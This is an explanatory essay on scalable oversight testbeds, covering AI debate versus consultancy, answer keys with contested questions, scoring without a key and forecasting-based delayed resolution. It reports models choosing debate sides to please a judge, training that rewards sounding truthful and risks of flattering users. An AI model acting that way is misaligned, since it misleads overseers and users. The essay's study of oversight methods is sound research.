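# Keeping contested questions in AI oversight tests when experts do not agree on the answers

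## What is an oversight testbed, and why are contested questions usually removed from it?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot fully check. Supervision, both in training and in use, includes marking the system's answers right or wrong, rewarding the better of two outputs, and pointing out faults. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Most people can mark a model's long division, but a reader who doesn't know the science may never notice where its forty-page report on public health policy goes wrong.

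An oversight testbed is a set of questions and rules that researchers use to compare how well different methods help a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and gives a verdict or a probability. Experimenters usually score the judge against a hard answer key, which lists a single correct answer to each question. A hard key can't accommodate contested questions, on which qualified experts still disagree after correcting the obvious mistakes. Researchers can keep such questions in a test in at least four ways: wait for later events or evidence to supply the answer, have a panel of experts adjudicate and write down its reasons, hide a known answer from the judge, or replace the single answer with a probability.

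### Why ordinary feedback runs out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common way of training an AI assistant. Human raters score or rank a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model towards the outputs the raters prefer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, training rewards the model for sounding truthful.

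*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well a human can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot arm. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person can't perform but can recognise when done well. In a third group, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to find, even when an explanation is attached. The paper proposes a protocol called debate for this third group. Two AI systems see the question, state opposing answers and take turns making short statements to a judge, who picks a winner. Since only one system can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

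Their intuition comes from the board game Go. A novice who cannot tell whether a champion's move was good can still watch two champions play on from that position and count the score at the end. Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which replaces the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time grows manageably with the size of the question. In the shortest contest, the first debater wins if it can find a statement that the program accepts no matter what the second debater replies. If the exchange runs for polynomially many steps and both sides play perfectly, the program can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than what the program could decide alone or by checking a single proposed answer. Irving and colleagues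 treat this result as an analogy. With human judges, the method depends on their claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they leave it to experiments to show where that holds.

### One debate, from question to score

Michael and colleagues ran such an experiment at New York University with human debaters, most of them from the university's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts used were science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Each question had four answers. The experimenters kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier annotators had most often marked as the best distractor, then randomly assigned one to each debater.

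Both debaters can see the story. The judge has never read it, so the probabilities the judge first gives the answers are usually close to even (between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates). The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater gets 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotation that the software verifies, so a round can reveal at most about 1.8% of the average story. The judge sees neither speech until both are in, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away. After each round the judge revises the probabilities and either accepts a small penalty for another round or stops. Once the judge stops, the experimenters reveal the correct answer.

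Suppose the judge ends by giving answer A a probability of 80%. If A is the answer in the key, the verdict counts as correct, and the judge's accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over many debates. The experimenters had already used the key to choose the two answers and to determine which debater they would call honest.

Accuracy alone throws away the difference between a judge at 51% and a judge at 99%. The Brier score keeps it. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower is better. For the judge at 80%:

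- if A is correct, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if A is wrong, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A judge who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A judge who is right four times in five averages 0.16 by saying 80% each time and 0.20 by claiming certainty, so exaggerating worsens the score. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead. It also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, whereas a single Brier score never exceeds 1.

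Debate's accuracy has to be compared with something, usually consultancy, in which one AI system (in this experiment, often a person) argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant the correct answer to defend half the time and doubled the length limits, so that a round of consultancy contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a listener hears from one unreliable expert, can't check the claims, and has nobody else to object to them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to a more everyday situation, a user deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Judges in the New York experiment reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

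### Sandwiching, and how the experts dropped out

The arrangement is a variant of sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter chooses a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who assess how well the non-experts did only at the end. Bowman and colleagues repeat Cotra's example, in which a group with no clinicians and no access to the medical literature tries to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. If clinicians later approve the results, there is some reason to trust the method of supervision in cases no clinician could check.

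For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by using multiple-choice questions whose existing answers stood in for the specialists. Participants answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams, or 100 from QuALITY under a five-minute limit, while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group of five who did very well unaided (84% on MMLU, against 57% for the others), because they were testing a method for people who lack the relevant knowledge.

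The relaxation makes experiments cheap and repeatable, and most debate experiments have adopted it. It also means that non-experts have to match a hard answer key, with one letter per question, rather than an expert's judgment. A clinician reviewing medical advice, for example, can answer that two treatments are both defensible, or that colleagues would disagree about the case.

### How experts build a key

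Samuel Bowman's slides for a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, present GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a harder testbed for debate. Another specialist in the question writer's subfield should be able to answer each question, while a capable scientist from a different field should struggle even with tens of minutes and access to Google. The experimenter therefore has an answer key, but the judge has to rely on the debaters.

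In the NYU post *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, David Rein, the lead author of GPQA, explains how its questions were checked. Specialists tried to answer one another's questions, and across the whole collection these validators matched the writer's answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been faulty. But when Rein's team read through the answers that differed from the writer's, they found that in a quarter of the cases the validator had stated or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases, about 9% of the total, as agreement brings the rate to 74%.

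Researchers mostly use a smaller "diamond" subset. A question got in if both of its expert validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Rein does not claim that every question in the subset therefore has one objectively right answer. A validator can choose the writer's answer for a different or wrong reason, so matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. He estimates that between 74% and 100% of the subset is objective. The upper figure assumes that such coincidences never happen. The lower is the agreement rate before any filtering, so it assumes that the filter did nothing. He guesses that the coincidences are rare, but calls this an intuition. The only check he can think of is to have writers and validators discuss every question.

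In one of his examples, a validator agreed with the answer to a question that contained an error. The question, on quantum computing, attached a mathematical description to a state when it belongs to a channel, the process acting on the state. The first validator admitted to a careless mistake, agreed that the writer's answer was right, noted that a solver could have found it by elimination, and liked the question a lot. The second validator pointed out that the wording was wrong.

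Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page, listed the best model's score as 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. By Rein's reasoning, a score above the objective share comes largely from a model's skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. We therefore can't tell from a score of 95% whether the subset has few errors or has more errors that models have learned to reproduce.

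Experts still disagree about some questions after repeated review. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard expert-written questions, reviewers from research universities audited two samples of 200, and the question writers could reply. Between the audits, the organisers removed or revised questions with problems like those found in the first audit. They still estimated that experts disagreed on 15.4% of the public set. On a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, and it rose to 25% when a single dissent was enough to flag a question, so disagreement rates depend partly on the counting rule. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later re-examination of the exam, let annotators label items valid, invalid or "uncertain". Annotators can accept an answer but doubt its rationale, and among the items that failed the first check, the written rationales were rated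 worse than the answers.

### The case for filtering

A wrong key corrupts the score, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Let *a* be the share of two-choice questions on which the judge is really right, and *e* the share on which the key is wrong. If the key's errors fall at random, the measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*,

because a judge also gets credit for being wrong in the same place as the key. Suppose judges are really right 80% of the time under debate and 70% under consultancy. With one key entry in ten wrong, the experimenter records 74% and 66%. The advantage of debate has shrunk from ten points to eight, and in general it shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*.

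If the errors in the answer key are random, debate still comes out ahead. But if they follow a popular misconception, an honest debater who talks the judge out of it lowers the judge's score, and the experimenter records the debater who defended it as the honest one. Enough errors of this kind would make debate come out behind.

Faulty questions are known to distort ordinary tests of AI systems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that wrong answer labels in popular tests hid real model failures. They revised examples from fifteen tests to remove wrong labels and ambiguous wording, and the leading models of the time still failed some elementary math word problems. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that as many as one benchmark in twenty is invalid and that the flaws can promote weaker models over better ones.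 The underlying study, *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), flags suspect questions in nine widely used benchmarks for expert review, and up to 84% of the flagged questions turn out to be faulty.

Rein is less worried about mistakes. He thinks faulty questions only lower the highest score a model can reach, and that scores below that limit are still valid, provided that models master the sound questions first. This works fairly well for ranking models by knowledge, but less well for a debate experiment, where a wrong answer key also reverses the roles of the honest and the dishonest debater. An experimenter testing whether debate beats consultancy therefore has good reason to remove any question whose answer is in doubt, including any question on which experts split.

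### What the filtered test leaves out

Filtering removes questions that stay hard even for well-informed readers. The QuALITY questions that remain are hard for the judge, who hasn't read the story, but easy for anyone who has. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and that most annotators with 45 seconds had got wrong. The text contains evidence that settles each question, and the honest debater's job is to find and quote it. On a contested question, both sides may quote real evidence, and a better-informed reader may still be undecided. Researchers who apply results from the filtered test to contested questions must assume that what helps a judge find settled facts also helps a judge weigh unsettled ones, and the filtered test has no questions that could check this assumption.

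Even tests that seem to include contested questions use a fixed answer key. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 but scored them all against the same factual ground truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose topics that lay judges would know little about, and they list as a limitation that no domain expert verified the statements.

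Debate was originally meant for more than questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues illustrated it with "Where should I go on vacation?", to which one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and with the question of whether to interview a job applicant. Neither question has an answer key, but the one experiment in the same paper used labelled images of handwritten digits. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question conceptual if people can make progress on it by weighing arguments but have neither an accessible correct answer nor an accepted method for reaching one. Its examples include whether humans have free will and whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. A test that includes only questions with verified answers would exclude these, however much extra validation was done.

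Many disputes are more ordinary. Suppose a school district asks whether a tutoring programme raises test scores enough to justify its cost. Ten qualified experts study the same evaluations. After they correct one another's mistakes, seven say yes and three say no.

The sentence contains two questions. The first is how much the programme raises scores, which is a matter of fact, though perhaps a hard one to establish. The second is whether a gain of that size justifies the money, which depends on what else the district could buy and how much it cares about test scores compared with, say, music lessons or smaller classes. All ten experts could accept the same estimate of the gain and still split seven to three. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) observe that people's answers mix facts and values when trainers ask them whether an outcome is better or worse. Irving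 and Askell expect some disagreement to remain however much people reflect. Julian Michael, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, doubts that researchers have any oversight signal for the part that depends on values.

Suppose a judge reads a debate about the programme and reports a 70% probability that the answer is yes. The judge's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no. The experimenter can't tell which score to use because experts don't agree on the answer.

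The usual remedy is to drop the question, but a small validation panel may miss the disagreement. Suppose the question writer records "yes" as the answer and draws two of the ten experts at random as validators. Both will say yes with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or about 47%. With five validators, the number used for some QuALITY questions, all five will still say yes about 8% of the time. In those cases the tutoring question enters the testbed with a hard key, and the experimenter records the debater who argues the position of three qualified experts as dishonest.

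## What goes wrong when a debate on a contested question is scored with no outside standard?

An experimenter who keeps the tutoring question in the testbed can still run the debate and record a verdict, but the verdict's value depends partly on why the ten experts disagree. There are at least five possible reasons.

| Source of disagreement | How it could divide the ten experts | What would end it |
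|---|---|---|
| A mistake | One expert takes a gain over two years for a gain over one | Pointing out the error |
| Ambiguous wording | "Raises test scores" means this year's scores to some experts and a lasting improvement to others | Rewriting the question |
| A fact not yet known | Nobody has tested the pupils a year after the tutoring stopped | Testing them |
| Different weighing of the same evidence | A small randomised trial finds almost no gain, a larger study without random assignment finds a big one, and the experts disagree about which to trust | Perhaps a better study |
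| Different values | The experts accept the same gain and the same cost, but some would rather pay for music lessons | No further fact about the programme |

More information can correct a mistake or supply a missing fact, but ambiguous wording has to be edited. When experts weigh the same studies differently, rereading those studies is unlikely to help. A large randomised trial might lead the two groups to agree, though an expert who distrusts results from a single city could discount the new trial as well. Information can also settle some disputes that look like conflicts of values. For example, a supporter of music lessons may drop the objection on learning that a separate grant pays for them. But if the experts still disagree after agreeing on all the consequences, they differ in what they care about.

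A vote of seven to three looks the same in every row of the table, so the experimenter can't tell from the count alone whether the question has a correct answer for the judge to find.

### What the remaining numbers measure

Without an answer key, the experimenter can still record how much a debate changes the judge's view, how often each debater wins, and how often judges agree.

Suppose a debate moves the judge's probability that the programme raised scores from 50% to 80%. The judge's Brier score improves if the programme did raise scores and worsens if it did not, but the experimenter sees the same 30-point shift either way.

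Agreement among judges is just as uninformative. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of a set of two-choice questions, each with one right answer. On the other 20%, exactly one of them is right, which adds 10 percentage points to their average accuracy. On the 80%, they may be right together or wrong together, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they agree on everything, the range widens to 0% to 100%. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only when judges have some tendency to be right and make their mistakes independently, and copies of one model probably share many mistakes. In their October 2026 study, which had an answer key, Carro and colleagues found that when copies of one model discussed a verdict, being in the majority mattered more than being correct.

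*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by much the same group, had four language models debate subjective questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. When both sides wrote at the same time, OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% of debates, GPT-4o in 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 61%. But every model argued both sides of every question, so if a question had a right answer, o3 argued against it half the time. Its win rates therefore measure how well it persuaded the judge, regardless of whether it was defending the right answer.

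### Debates on questions of opinion

Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether a model argues better for something it believes, so they first measured the models' beliefs. They asked each of four models 250 questions about moral scenarios and 50 opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each question five times, required a clear stance, and took the most common answer as the model's prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 of the 300. A "belief" here is a stable answer, and they describe this way of measuring belief as relatively weak.

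The filter probably removed contested questions more often than clear ones, since a model is more likely to change its answer on a close call. The remaining questions include some that few people would call dilemmas, such as whether to look up answers during an online exam and whether a web developer should disable all privacy settings to make money from the data.

Before some of the debates, the experimenters described the judge to a debater and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote the description to clash with the debater's earlier answer. For example, they would tell a model that had put duty above retribution that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models switched sides much more often than they did without a description. The actual judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. A debater that can choose its side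 may therefore choose based on what it expects the judge to like.

Speaking order also affected who won. When the models took turns, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying and had the last word. Second speakers won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models.

Carro and colleagues found that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior belief. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. They read this result as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

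Another possible explanation is the judge's own prior beliefs. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different models arguing, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancy. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part in this consistency. If the judge and the debaters started with the same opinion, as they probably did about cheating in an exam, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for what the judge already thought. The experimenters did not measure the judge's beliefs, so they can't separate the two explanations.

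They also asked GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, to compare pairs of arguments that one debater had written on the same question, one for its prior belief and one against. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though debaters won more often when arguing for their belief. An experimenter who used wins to find the better answer would therefore tend to favor the opposite side from one who used the quality ratings. Carro and colleagues state that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, so there is no way to tell which measure, if either, favors the correct answer.

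### Is a tie the right verdict?

Perhaps a good judge should call a tie when people are divided on a question, and the experimenter could score judges by how often they do. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They took about 900 two-answer questions from ten datasets and sorted them into seven categories: moral dilemmas, disputes about causes, ambiguous language, unsolved problems, matters of taste, public controversies, and cultural or social norms.

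For datasets that recorded how people had answered, Radharapu and colleagues generally kept a question only if the most popular answer had no more than 70% of the votes. The tutoring question, with its seven-to-three split, would just qualify. However, the votes came from crowdworkers and internet users, so they show that the public is divided but not whether experts are. For datasets without votes, the researchers relied on their own judgment or on how the original collectors had described the questions.

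They tested five models in four roles, always with a neutral option:

- answering the question directly, with "debatable" as a permitted reply;
- judging two short written answers side by side, one for each stance;
- scoring the same two answers separately from 0 to 10, where equal scores counted as neutral;
- judging a three-round debate between two models.

On the public controversies taken from the website ProCon, Radharapu and colleagues recorded these percentages of neutral responses:

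| Model | Answering | Judging side by side | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0 | 26 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 30 | 38 |

The overall pattern was similar, with models fairly neutral when they answered a question and taking sides when they judged it. There were exceptions on ambiguous language, where most of the models already took sides when answering, and both Llama models were more neutral after a debate (Llama 3.1 8B went from 10% to 59%). The neutrality in the first column is also partly due to the prompt. In preliminary trials that didn't offer a neutral option, GPT-4o often picked an answer. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

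The arguments had little effect on how often a judge called a tie. Averaged over all the datasets, GPT-4o called a tie in 33% to 40% of debates, depending on which model was arguing. The range was 8% to 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 62% to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. An experimenter who used the tie rate to gauge how open the questions were would get a different answer from each judge.

These figures count against the judges only if a tie was the right verdict. One of the questions is "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" People disagree about it, but a judge who looks at the historical and scientific evidence has good reason to favor one side. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question belongs among those with no consensus. They add that disagreement doesn't always call for neutrality, since a developer may want its model to take a position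 on, say, whether drinking alcohol is legal in a particular country.

Another of their examples is whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, a question of fact on which studies have given mixed results. The models tended to answer "no", which may be right or wrong, but the neutrality score counts it as a failure either way. A judge who calls a tie every time also gets a perfect score, because the benchmark contains no settled questions on which a tie would be a mistake.

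Some of the drop in neutrality may come from the change of task. The prompts for judging written answers asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. A model can, without contradiction, hold that a question is debatable and that one of two 100-word answers to it is better written. Radharapu and colleagues saw signs of this in the transcripts, where judges focused on how well a position was reasoned and presented, and often called a tie when both sides had argued well. Even so, a model's caution when answering is a poor guide to how it will behave as a judge. Deciding whether the judge should have been cautious requires evidence from outside the debate for each question.

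### What can be checked without a key

Some errors show up without an answer key because they break a rule that holds whatever the answer is. If exactly one of two debaters will win, their chances of winning must add up to 100%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this rule to test ten models in 60 debates on policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debate had three rounds. After writing each speech, the debater placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory.

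The average bet was 72.9% in the opening round, before either side had read the other's case, and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up putting their own chances of winning above 75%.

Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each debater bet before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so the two had different information, and both could have had some reason to feel ahead. But that difference can't explain the average bet. Half of all debaters win, so well-calibrated bets must average 50%, and the final bets averaged 33 points more than that.

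The high bets might also have reflected an assumption that the opponent was a weaker model. Prasad and Nguyen therefore had models debate copies of themselves and said so in the prompt. The average bet still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. Prompting models to consider how the opponent could win limited the rise to about three points, but bets still ended at around 70%.

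When the prompt stated the odds, the debaters passed the check in the opening round because they had been given the number, so their passing is not evidence that they could judge a debate. The sum-to-one rule also can't identify the winner. Prasad and Nguyen tried to do that with a jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates, and it chose the side opposing the motion in 71.7%, even though the motions were meant to be balanced. The jury may have been biased, or the opposing side may have had better arguments. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't tell which without verdicts from human experts, so they did not rest their main findings on the jury.

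Checks on a judge have the same limit. An experimenter can verify that the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no" sum to one, and that the verdict stays the same when the debaters swap places or the judge reads the debate a second time. Failing one of these checks shows that something is wrong with the judge, but a judge who answers "yes, 90%" to every question would pass them all, even if every correct answer were "no."

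### The objection to subjective questions

Carro and colleagues went back to questions with verifiable answers for their October 2026 study. They explain that a debate on a subjective question may change what a judge believes without improving the judgment, so it need not produce a better signal for training a model to be honest and truthful. They wanted topics that had an identifiable right answer but on which lay people would still have some opinion. These aims conflict because people tend to hold stronger opinions on subjects such as polarised political issues, which often have no objective answer to score against.

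Carro and colleagues defended the use of subjective questions in their 2025 experiment. They argued that people may well use debate to train models on such questions, and that poor training signals could teach models to flatter users or could amplify biases. An experimenter can detect some of these problems without an answer key. For example, if the verdict depends on who speaks second, something other than the merits of the answers is affecting it.

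The defence is right that subjective questions can expose a faulty procedure. But they can't show that a procedure without those faults leads judges to better answers, which is what an experimenter comparing debate with consultancy needs to know. The objection also applies when experts disagree about an unknown fact. A right answer exists, but until someone finds it, the experimenter can't tell whether a judge has moved towards it or away from it.

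Suppose that debate moves one judge from 50% to 80% on whether the tutoring raised scores, and consultancy moves another from 50% to 30%. A substitute for the answer key must score these two judges differently, and over many questions it must give better scores to the judges whose answers are closer to the truth or, where the truth is out of reach, better supported by the evidence. It has to come from a source other than the judge, the debaters or copies of them, because otherwise a bias they share would count as success. The experimenter must also set it without regard to who won the debate, because otherwise a persuasive debater could influence the standard as well as the judge's answer. The experimenter also has to say whether it covers the whole question or only the factual part, as a later test of the pupils would.

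## Can later events or later evidence supply the missing answer?

Suppose the school district filled its tutoring places by lottery and plans to test everyone who entered the lottery in May 2028, a year after the tutoring stops. Judges and debaters cannot influence the result, and the people marking the tests need not know about the debate. An experimenter can record the judges' probabilities now and score them when the result arrives. This is an example of delayed resolution, which means scoring a judgment only after a later event or later evidence has settled the question.

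The experimenter would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Write the question together with a resolution rule, which fixes what will count as "yes" and where the answer will come from. "Does the tutoring raise test scores?" might become "On the state mathematics test of May 2028, will the lottery winners average at least three points more than the losers, according to the district's published report?" The rule also has to cover the possibility that no report appears, usually by cancelling the question.
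2. Fix the date by which the report must appear, and the date of the latest evidence that participants may use.
3. Assign the two answers to the debaters at random, run the debate, and record the transcript and the judge's final probability. Give the same question to a different judge under consultancy.
4. Wait.
5. Have someone who hasn't read the transcripts apply the resolution rule.
6. Compute each judge's Brier score (the squared gap between probability and outcome) and compare the averages for debate and consultancy.

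Using later events as the answer key also changes what the debaters know. In the New York experiment, both debaters could read the story that contained the answer. If the answer depends on a test that pupils have yet to sit, nobody can look it up, and the experimenter learns only afterwards which debater was defending the right answer. A debater may have read more studies than the judge, or reason about them better, but is also uncertain. This kind of experiment therefore measures whether debate helps a judge weigh incomplete evidence, which could not be measured with the QuALITY questions.

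### Writing questions that will resolve

Good resolution rules are hard to write. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has had to cancel about 8% of its questions, even though its staff and users curate them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tried to automate the work with language models. Agents with web access turned 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents rated each draft for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an agent could later find the answer, and only drafts with the top rating on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, written around the start of October 2025 and due to resolve by the end of that year.

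In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand. Three should have been cancelled because the data source was unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The models had reversed the answer to two questions and answered two that they should have cancelled. From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their questions are verifiable and unambiguous and that about 95% of the resolutions are correct.

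Both figures are quite uncertain because they come from only 100 hand-checked questions. The 95% interval for the share needing cancellation is 1.1% to 8.4%. That range includes the rate at Metaculus, so the claim to have done better than a human-curated site is weaker than it looks. Outside forecasters who rated a separate sample called 8.1% of the questions ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Even rare errors by the resolver penalise a confident judge. If the resolver reverses 2% of answers at random, a judge who gives 99% to events that happen 99% of the time will match only about 97% of the recorded outcomes and look overconfident.

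Questions whose answer is "no" can be especially hard to resolve, because doing so requires showing that something did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that no names had been added. Scientific questions present the same difficulty if researchers don't publish a trial that finds no effect.

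More skilled forecasters do score better on these questions. About 29% resolved "yes", so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.21, where lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134. But Bosse and colleagues selected questions that were uncertain and easy to check, and did not measure whether experts disagreed about them. For example, many forecasters may have given similar probabilities that Bulgaria would receive eight fighter jets by December.

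### Experiments in which AI forecasters exchange arguments

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. Three models forecast each question independently. Each then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and gave a new one, and the group's forecast was the median. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. In half the conditions all three models had the same background information, and in the rest each had a different piece of it.

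Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts with log loss, a logarithmic score on which lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before exchange | After exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

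Forecasts improved by about 4% when different models read one another's reasoning, but not when copies of the same model did. The one significant result is fragile because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. They had expected the largest gains when each model had a different piece of information, but the background information did not improve the forecasts, so the models had little to pool.

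In the forecasting study in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google predicted the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. For each of the 44 events, the experimenters gathered 12 independent forecasts, then had four groups of three models discuss the event in very short messages until each group agreed on a team and a probability. The averaged forecasts from these discussions were more accurate than the averaged independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. The discussion forecasts were also statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, although the models had no access to search and their training data ended at least ten months before the tournament.

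The market's favourites won 35 of the 44 events. If the models' initial forecasts gave the favourites too low a probability, any process that made those forecasts more confident would have improved their scores, whether or not the models had exchanged good arguments. Google's model on its own also beat the deliberating groups, though nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best.

Both experiments had cooperating models pool their views, with no assigned sides and no judge. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues themselves distinguish this from debate. Neither they, nor Schneider and Schramm, nor Bosse and colleagues had opposed debaters argue forecasting questions before a judge, so their results don't show whether debate would beat consultancy on such questions. The gains from discussion may not carry over to debate, because a model in a discussion can drop an argument once another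 model has exposed its weakness, whereas a debater has to keep defending its assigned answer. But a debater also has a reason to look for weaknesses that three models trying to agree might not pursue.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 50%, and judges report 50% after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. If the answer turns out to be "yes", the Brier score is 0.25 for debate and 0.16 for consultancy. If it is "no", the scores are 0.25 and 0.36. Although debate produced the better probability, it scores worse by 0.09 on half the questions and better by 0.11 on the other half, for an average advantage of 0.01.

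To put this generally, let *p* be the true probability, *d* the error of the worse protocol, and *Y* the outcome (1 or 0). The difference between the two Brier scores on one question is

(*p* + *d* − *Y*)² − (*p* − *Y*)² = *d*² + 2*d*(*p* − *Y*).

Over many questions *Y* averages *p*, so the last term averages zero and the expected difference is *d*², or 0.01 for an error of 0.10. The last term also causes the noise, with a standard deviation of 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Near even odds, that is about 0.10 for the same error, ten times the difference the experimenter hopes to detect.

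The standard formula for the number of independent questions, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 / 0.01)² = 7.84 × 100 = 784.

The number falls quickly as the error grows.

| Error of the worse protocol | Expected Brier difference | Questions needed near even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3,136 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 784 |
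| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 349 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 196 |

On these assumptions, a tournament the size of Schneider and Schramm's could reliably detect an error of 0.20 but not one of 0.10.

The figure of 784 is optimistic because it holds only if one protocol reports the exact truth. Suppose debate judges are off by 0.10 and consultancy judges by 0.14, each in a random direction. The expected Brier difference is still about 0.01, but the two judges' probabilities are further apart. This raises the standard deviation to about 0.17, so the experimenter would need around 2,500 questions.

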